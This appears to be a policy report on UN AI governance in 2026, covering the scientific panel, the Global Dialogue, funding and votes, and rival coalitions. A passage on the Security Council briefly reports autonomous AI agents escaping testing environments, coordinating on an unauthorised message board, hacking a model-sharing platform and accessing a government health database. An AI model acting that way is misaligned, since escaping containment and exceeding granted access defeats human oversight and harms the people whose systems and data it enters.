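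The report estimates that the United States holds about 75 per cent of the capacity of the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). The report also warns that the gains from AI investment are concentrating in a few companies and countries, which affects access, competition and geopolitical influence.

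Besides hardware, the Panel says, countries differ in their ability to train specialists, regulate AI effectively and influence international rules. According to Media Rights Agenda's summary of the report, *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and 118 countries take no active part in the major discussions on AI governance. The figure of 118 matches the Advisory Body's count from 2024. If it comes from that count, it is weak evidence about participation since then, and many of the 118 probably voted to appoint the Panel. Ressa told governments that the report also contains evidence of how AI leaves most languages behind.

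These findings give smaller states an agreed reference for arguments they were already making. The report contains less about the most advanced systems. Bengio said it discusses at some length AI agents, which make decisions without constant human supervision. But he said it deals only "very briefly" with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design their own successors, although he described this as the leading companies' plan. He also said that science could not yet ensure that AI systems follow their instructions.

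The members' backgrounds affected what the panel emphasised. Ressa said that members from the "global majority" had pushed for attention to AI's opportunities, while the scientists also knew the risks. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree move towards the centre.

She said the subjects under discussion for the thematic briefs included the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and uses of AI in space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. The European Union had included the environment and children among the subjects it proposed that morning. She did not name finance or technology transfer, the G77's main concerns. A full annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027.

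### How well do the safeguards work?

Governments worry most about the Panel's ties to industry. The European Union, Pakistan and Uganda raised conflicts of interest in June, and Oweke doubts that the Panel can escape company influence when four of its members work for large technology firms. Ressa answered that members disclose conflicts continuously, that confidentiality rules apply, and that the Panel strictly limits who can see its documents or attend its meetings. These measures make it harder for an employer to interfere directly, but they are hard for outsiders to check. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose conflicts but does not require the disclosures to be published, and Ressa said that members raise concerns about undue influence among themselves.

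The panel also depends on industry, less visibly, for the evidence it reviews. Companies fund much of AI research, and Oweke argues that this favours commercial applications over studies of AI's effects on society. A panel that only synthesises existing work inherits this bias, however honest its members are. In a press release, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the realities recorded in the report as "independently verified", which is too strong for a review of other people's research. Still, Morocco's delegate had a point when he told the June hearing that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that build it. The panel gives governments a second source that, though imperfect, is most valuable to those that cannot afford their own.

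Donors could also influence the Panel, because the resolution provides no new budget for it and invites voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. Donors' names must be public, a rule added in the third revision. In June, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings, which he considered vital. Nobody has shown that a donor has steered the Panel's work, but publishing donors' names would only reveal any dependence on them, without preventing it.

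The resolution also does not say how the Panel should weigh evidence, review drafts or settle disputes. Oweke, who helped negotiate the resolution, calls it "vague" and says governments adopted it out of political expediency because they could not agree on more. In February, the United Kingdom urged the Panel's members to write and publish their own procedures. By June they had some procedures in place. Any member could challenge wording, or reject the final text and have the dissent printed at the end, but none could veto the text. Bengio said nobody had used the option to dissent. The British delegate asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and what part outsiders had played in the drafting. The co-chairs described their working methods at length but did not answer either question at the hearing.

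## What have smaller states obtained from the Global Dialogue and the UN debates of 2026?

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the second body promised by the Global Digital Compact, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Two smaller states chaired it, and its published summary lists poorer countries' shortage of computing power, data and skills near the top. The meeting did not commit anyone to paying to address that shortage, or commit the United States or China to anything on frontier AI. In November, developing countries split over Russia's attempt to pass a General Assembly resolution on the Dialogue's first year.

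### What the Dialogue can produce

The United Nations describes the Dialogue as a platform for governments and others to discuss international cooperation and share best practices and lessons learned. Its purposes do not include making rules, but its agenda includes subjects that matter to countries without AI companies, such as capacity gaps, high-performance computing, and open-source software, data and models.

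Under draft rules from July 2025, the General Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country (United Nations, 2025). The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary. The co-chairs for Geneva were the UN ambassadors of Estonia, Rein Tammsaar, and El Salvador, Egriselda López. Governments do not have to approve the summary, so no delegation can delete a sentence it dislikes, but any government can say that it never agreed to the text.

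Under the same draft, a firmer result would come later, in a negotiated declaration of "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The co-chairs of the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, are expected to work towards such understandings, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University. There may be no third session. The Panel's members have three-year terms, but the Assembly has so far mandated only one more meeting of the Dialogue, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

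### The Geneva session

More than 3,000 people attended the session, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Tanner and colleagues call the session the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members sat at the same table. Every member could attend, but CADE's count of 163 delegations means that at least 30 did not.

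The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, rather than a minister. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for the European Union, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. It identifies four areas of emerging convergence, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

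1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life cycle of AI systems.
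4. Governing AI is beyond the power of any one state, company or organisation, and the UN's universal membership makes it a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

The first two points are close to what the G77 has asked for since 2024. Asking for capacity, and not just finished products, is useful to its members because a country that only has access to a foreign chatbot cannot adapt, inspect or replace it. None of the four points refers to testing before release, frontier models or loss of control, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the session's four themes. According to IISD, Secretary-General António Guterres had also listed safety and "red lines" as the first two of his four priorities, ahead of capacity and transparency.

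The consultations before the session help explain the omission. Tanner and colleagues report that they drew over 1,500 written submissions and that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first. Governments without frontier developers can do little about how others train a model, so it is reasonable for them to ask for what they lack. But if they use most of their influence to seek access, they leave the safety of frontier models to the countries that build them.

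The summary's language on human rights is loose. Governments need only "consider" rights, whereas the American resolution of March 2024 called on them to stop using systems they could not operate in line with human rights law. Governments that would disagree about surveillance or censorship can more easily accept such general wording. Protecting children is easier to agree on. The G7's leaders had adopted a declaration on it three weeks earlier, and Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva.

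Outside observers were divided about the session's value. At a closed discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, more than one participant saw it as the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Others found its discussions abstract and the way forward unclear. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* welcomed the Dialogue as a beginning, but called for governments to recognise that AI systems can reinforce inequality within countries as well as between them.

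### The fund for capacity building

The proposed AI fund shows how a specific demand can be weakened at the UN. The Compact's first draft set a target of 100 million dollars for the fund, but the version governments adopted in September 2024 only asked the Secretary-General to consider it among options for voluntary financing.

The areas of convergence from Geneva call for "sustained investment" without specifying an amount, donor or date. Guterres asked the meeting for "locked-in access" for developing countries, a phrase that also leaves open who would supply the computing power and on what terms. Smaller states have kept the subject on the agenda for more than two years, but the text has moved from a fund with a target to a general appeal.

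Some governments cannot afford even to attend. In November, Zambia complained that nobody had secured the resources that developing countries, particularly the least developed, would need to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. The UN had not guaranteed funding for officials' travel, which would cost far less than a computing centre.

### Frontier AI reaches the Security Council

In September 2026, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Debate, the annual round of speeches by national leaders. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). With two thirds of speakers now raising AI, the subject is no longer confined to a few rich countries. In the UN's own account of the speeches, the main concerns were control, accountability and equitable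 access. The count measures only attention, so a leader who wants binding rules is counted the same as one who wants data centres.

Days before the session opened, Guterres had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and inequality as "three existential threats". Recent incidents supported his concern about AI. The Panel published a brief on autonomous OpenAI agents that had broken out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Countries that build no frontier models can therefore be harmed when those models fail, so smaller states have a direct interest in safety, which their submissions to the Dialogue hardly reflected.

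The Security Council held a ministerial briefing on frontier AI the same day. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France convened the briefing during its Council presidency, and its foreign minister chaired it. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

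France is a smaller state only in the sense used in this report, and its permanent seat on the Security Council gave it a regular turn in the presidency. Fiji or Malta could hold the presidency only while they had one of the ten elected seats. France obtained a place on the agenda, because a briefing lets governments state positions without requiring a decision.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports a similar American objection from 2025, when the United States voted against an Assembly resolution on military AI because it might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States remains willing to attend UN meetings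 on AI but objects when they might lead to obligations, and it can use its veto to block any in the Security Council.

### The vote on the Russian draft

In late November, the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on the Panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Russian media reported 42 abstentions. The newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text. By comparison, China's resolution of July 2024 had more than 140 sponsors.

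Most of the draft's content was familiar. Its 13 paragraphs leave out military AI and require respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, reports that the draft supports technology transfer, digital sovereignty and linguistic diversity. The draft also affirms a central coordinating role for the UN in the global discussion of AI. Negotiators had weakened "central" to "important" during the Compact talks, so Russia was trying to restore wording that developing countries had lost in 2024.

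Opponents objected mainly to procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, argued that the text broke with a previous commitment and tried to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before its substantive talks had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus. During the talks, other governments had accused Russia of quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary and giving too much attention to open-source technology. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said his delegation had removed the most problematic passages, but the United States still complained that the text favoured particular technologies.

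Chumakov gave a different explanation for the opposition. He said that some states did not want the UN to give priority to developing countries' needs, or to record concern that a few companies and countries control the technology. This may be true of some of the 57, but it does not explain why so many developing countries also withheld their support. Two other votes give a sense of scale:

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstentions |
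|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly on the Panel's experts, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| Second Committee on the Russian AI draft, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |
| Second Committee on international trade and development, same meeting | 134 | 3 | 47 |

The committee decided 12 of its 13 texts that day by recorded vote, so a recorded vote on the AI text was not unusual. But at least 55 countries that supported the trade text did not support the one on AI. Even if every yes vote had come from the G77, at least 55 of its 134 members would have voted no, abstained or stayed away.

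Mexico voted yes but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. So it shared some of the opponents' concern about procedure, but did not consider it serious enough to reject a text on development.

Zambia's abstention is the most telling because it had co-chaired the Compact talks, sponsored both 2024 resolutions and, with China, led a group of friends on AI capacity building. It had as much reason as any government to welcome more language on developing countries' needs, but it abstained over the lack of funding for the second Dialogue. Russia could have supported another paragraph on capacity building without giving anything up, but that paragraph would not have funded a Zambian official's travel to New York.

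Paraguay voted against the draft. In February it had been the only country to join the United States in opposing the Panel, as Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reported. Two such votes in one year suggest that it sides with the United States on UN involvement in AI generally, whatever it thought of this draft.

Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, calls the result the UN's deepest recorded split on AI and interprets it as a contest between American, European and Chinese ideas of regulation. The vote supports the first claim better than the second. Norway and the United States both rejected the Russian draft, though they wanted nearly opposite things from international governance. Two months before the vote, Norway had asked for mandatory tests of frontier models, a far stricter demand than anything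 reported from the draft.

The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December. If countries vote as they did in committee, it will pass. The greater setback for smaller states may come in May, when the Dialogue's co-chairs start looking for common understandings among governments that have just voted against each other over the Dialogue.

### Other places to go

Smaller states also joined or helped create several other arrangements in 2026. Unless noted otherwise, the table is based on Tanner and colleagues.

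| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian declaration, September (Mills) | 22 countries, without the United States, China or the United Kingdom | A call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, and possibly an international oversight body |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed the founding agreement in July, on China's initiative | Policy coordination and capacity building, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai |
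| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Cooperation on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, with some funding |
| AI for Good Global Commission | About 44 heads of state, UN officials and company executives | Direct contact with Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and others |
| Deal on AI incidents (Center on International Cooperation) | The United States and China | A narrow bilateral arrangement |

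Several governments take part in more than one AI initiative. El Salvador joined Pax Silica, an American initiative, less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue. Costa Rica, whose ambassador had helped steer the talks on the Dialogue's rules, also joined Pax Silica. Estonia, the other co-chair, has a seat on the AI for Good commission. The UN is one of several places where these governments pursue their interests, and joining an American initiative does not prevent them from leading a UN process that Washington distrusts.

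A government with few diplomats could sensibly send them to Washington or Shanghai before the UN, because of what Pax Silica and China can offer. Pax Silica has announced funding for about three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, and its first project is a system for tracking shipments through Panama's ports. The money supports American supply chains more than Panamanian research, but it is more definite than anything the UN fund has offered. China promises training and open-source cooperation, which suit countries that cannot afford the most expensive models.

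Like-minded countries can also ask for more when they do not need everyone's consent. The 22 signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian declaration said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Advisory Body had declined to recommend in 2024. Mills objects that such a body would achieve little without the leading developers' home countries. Their absence would be a serious problem for inspections, which would have to take place mostly in the United States and China, but less so for testing, because governments can make tests a condition of selling a model in their own markets. The EU's AI Act already applies to systems used in the EU wherever their developers are based, although the EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

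The UN's advantage is that it includes countries the other arrangements leave out. At least about 120 of its 193 members have signed none of the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica. Countries that have joined the Chinese organisation or Pax Silica depend on China or the United States, which can change the terms. The deal on incidents between those two powers excludes all other countries, including one whose database an American company's agent has entered. At the UN, Australia can raise such a case in front of both powers, and a country that belongs to no coalition can support it.

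The Center on International Cooperation thinks the UN's processes might eventually bring the narrower efforts together. This would help smaller states most if a coalition brought a detailed proposal, such as a common test for frontier models, and other governments could amend and join it through the Dialogue. The split in November and the American position make that harder, but neither prevents 22 countries from presenting their proposal in New York in May.
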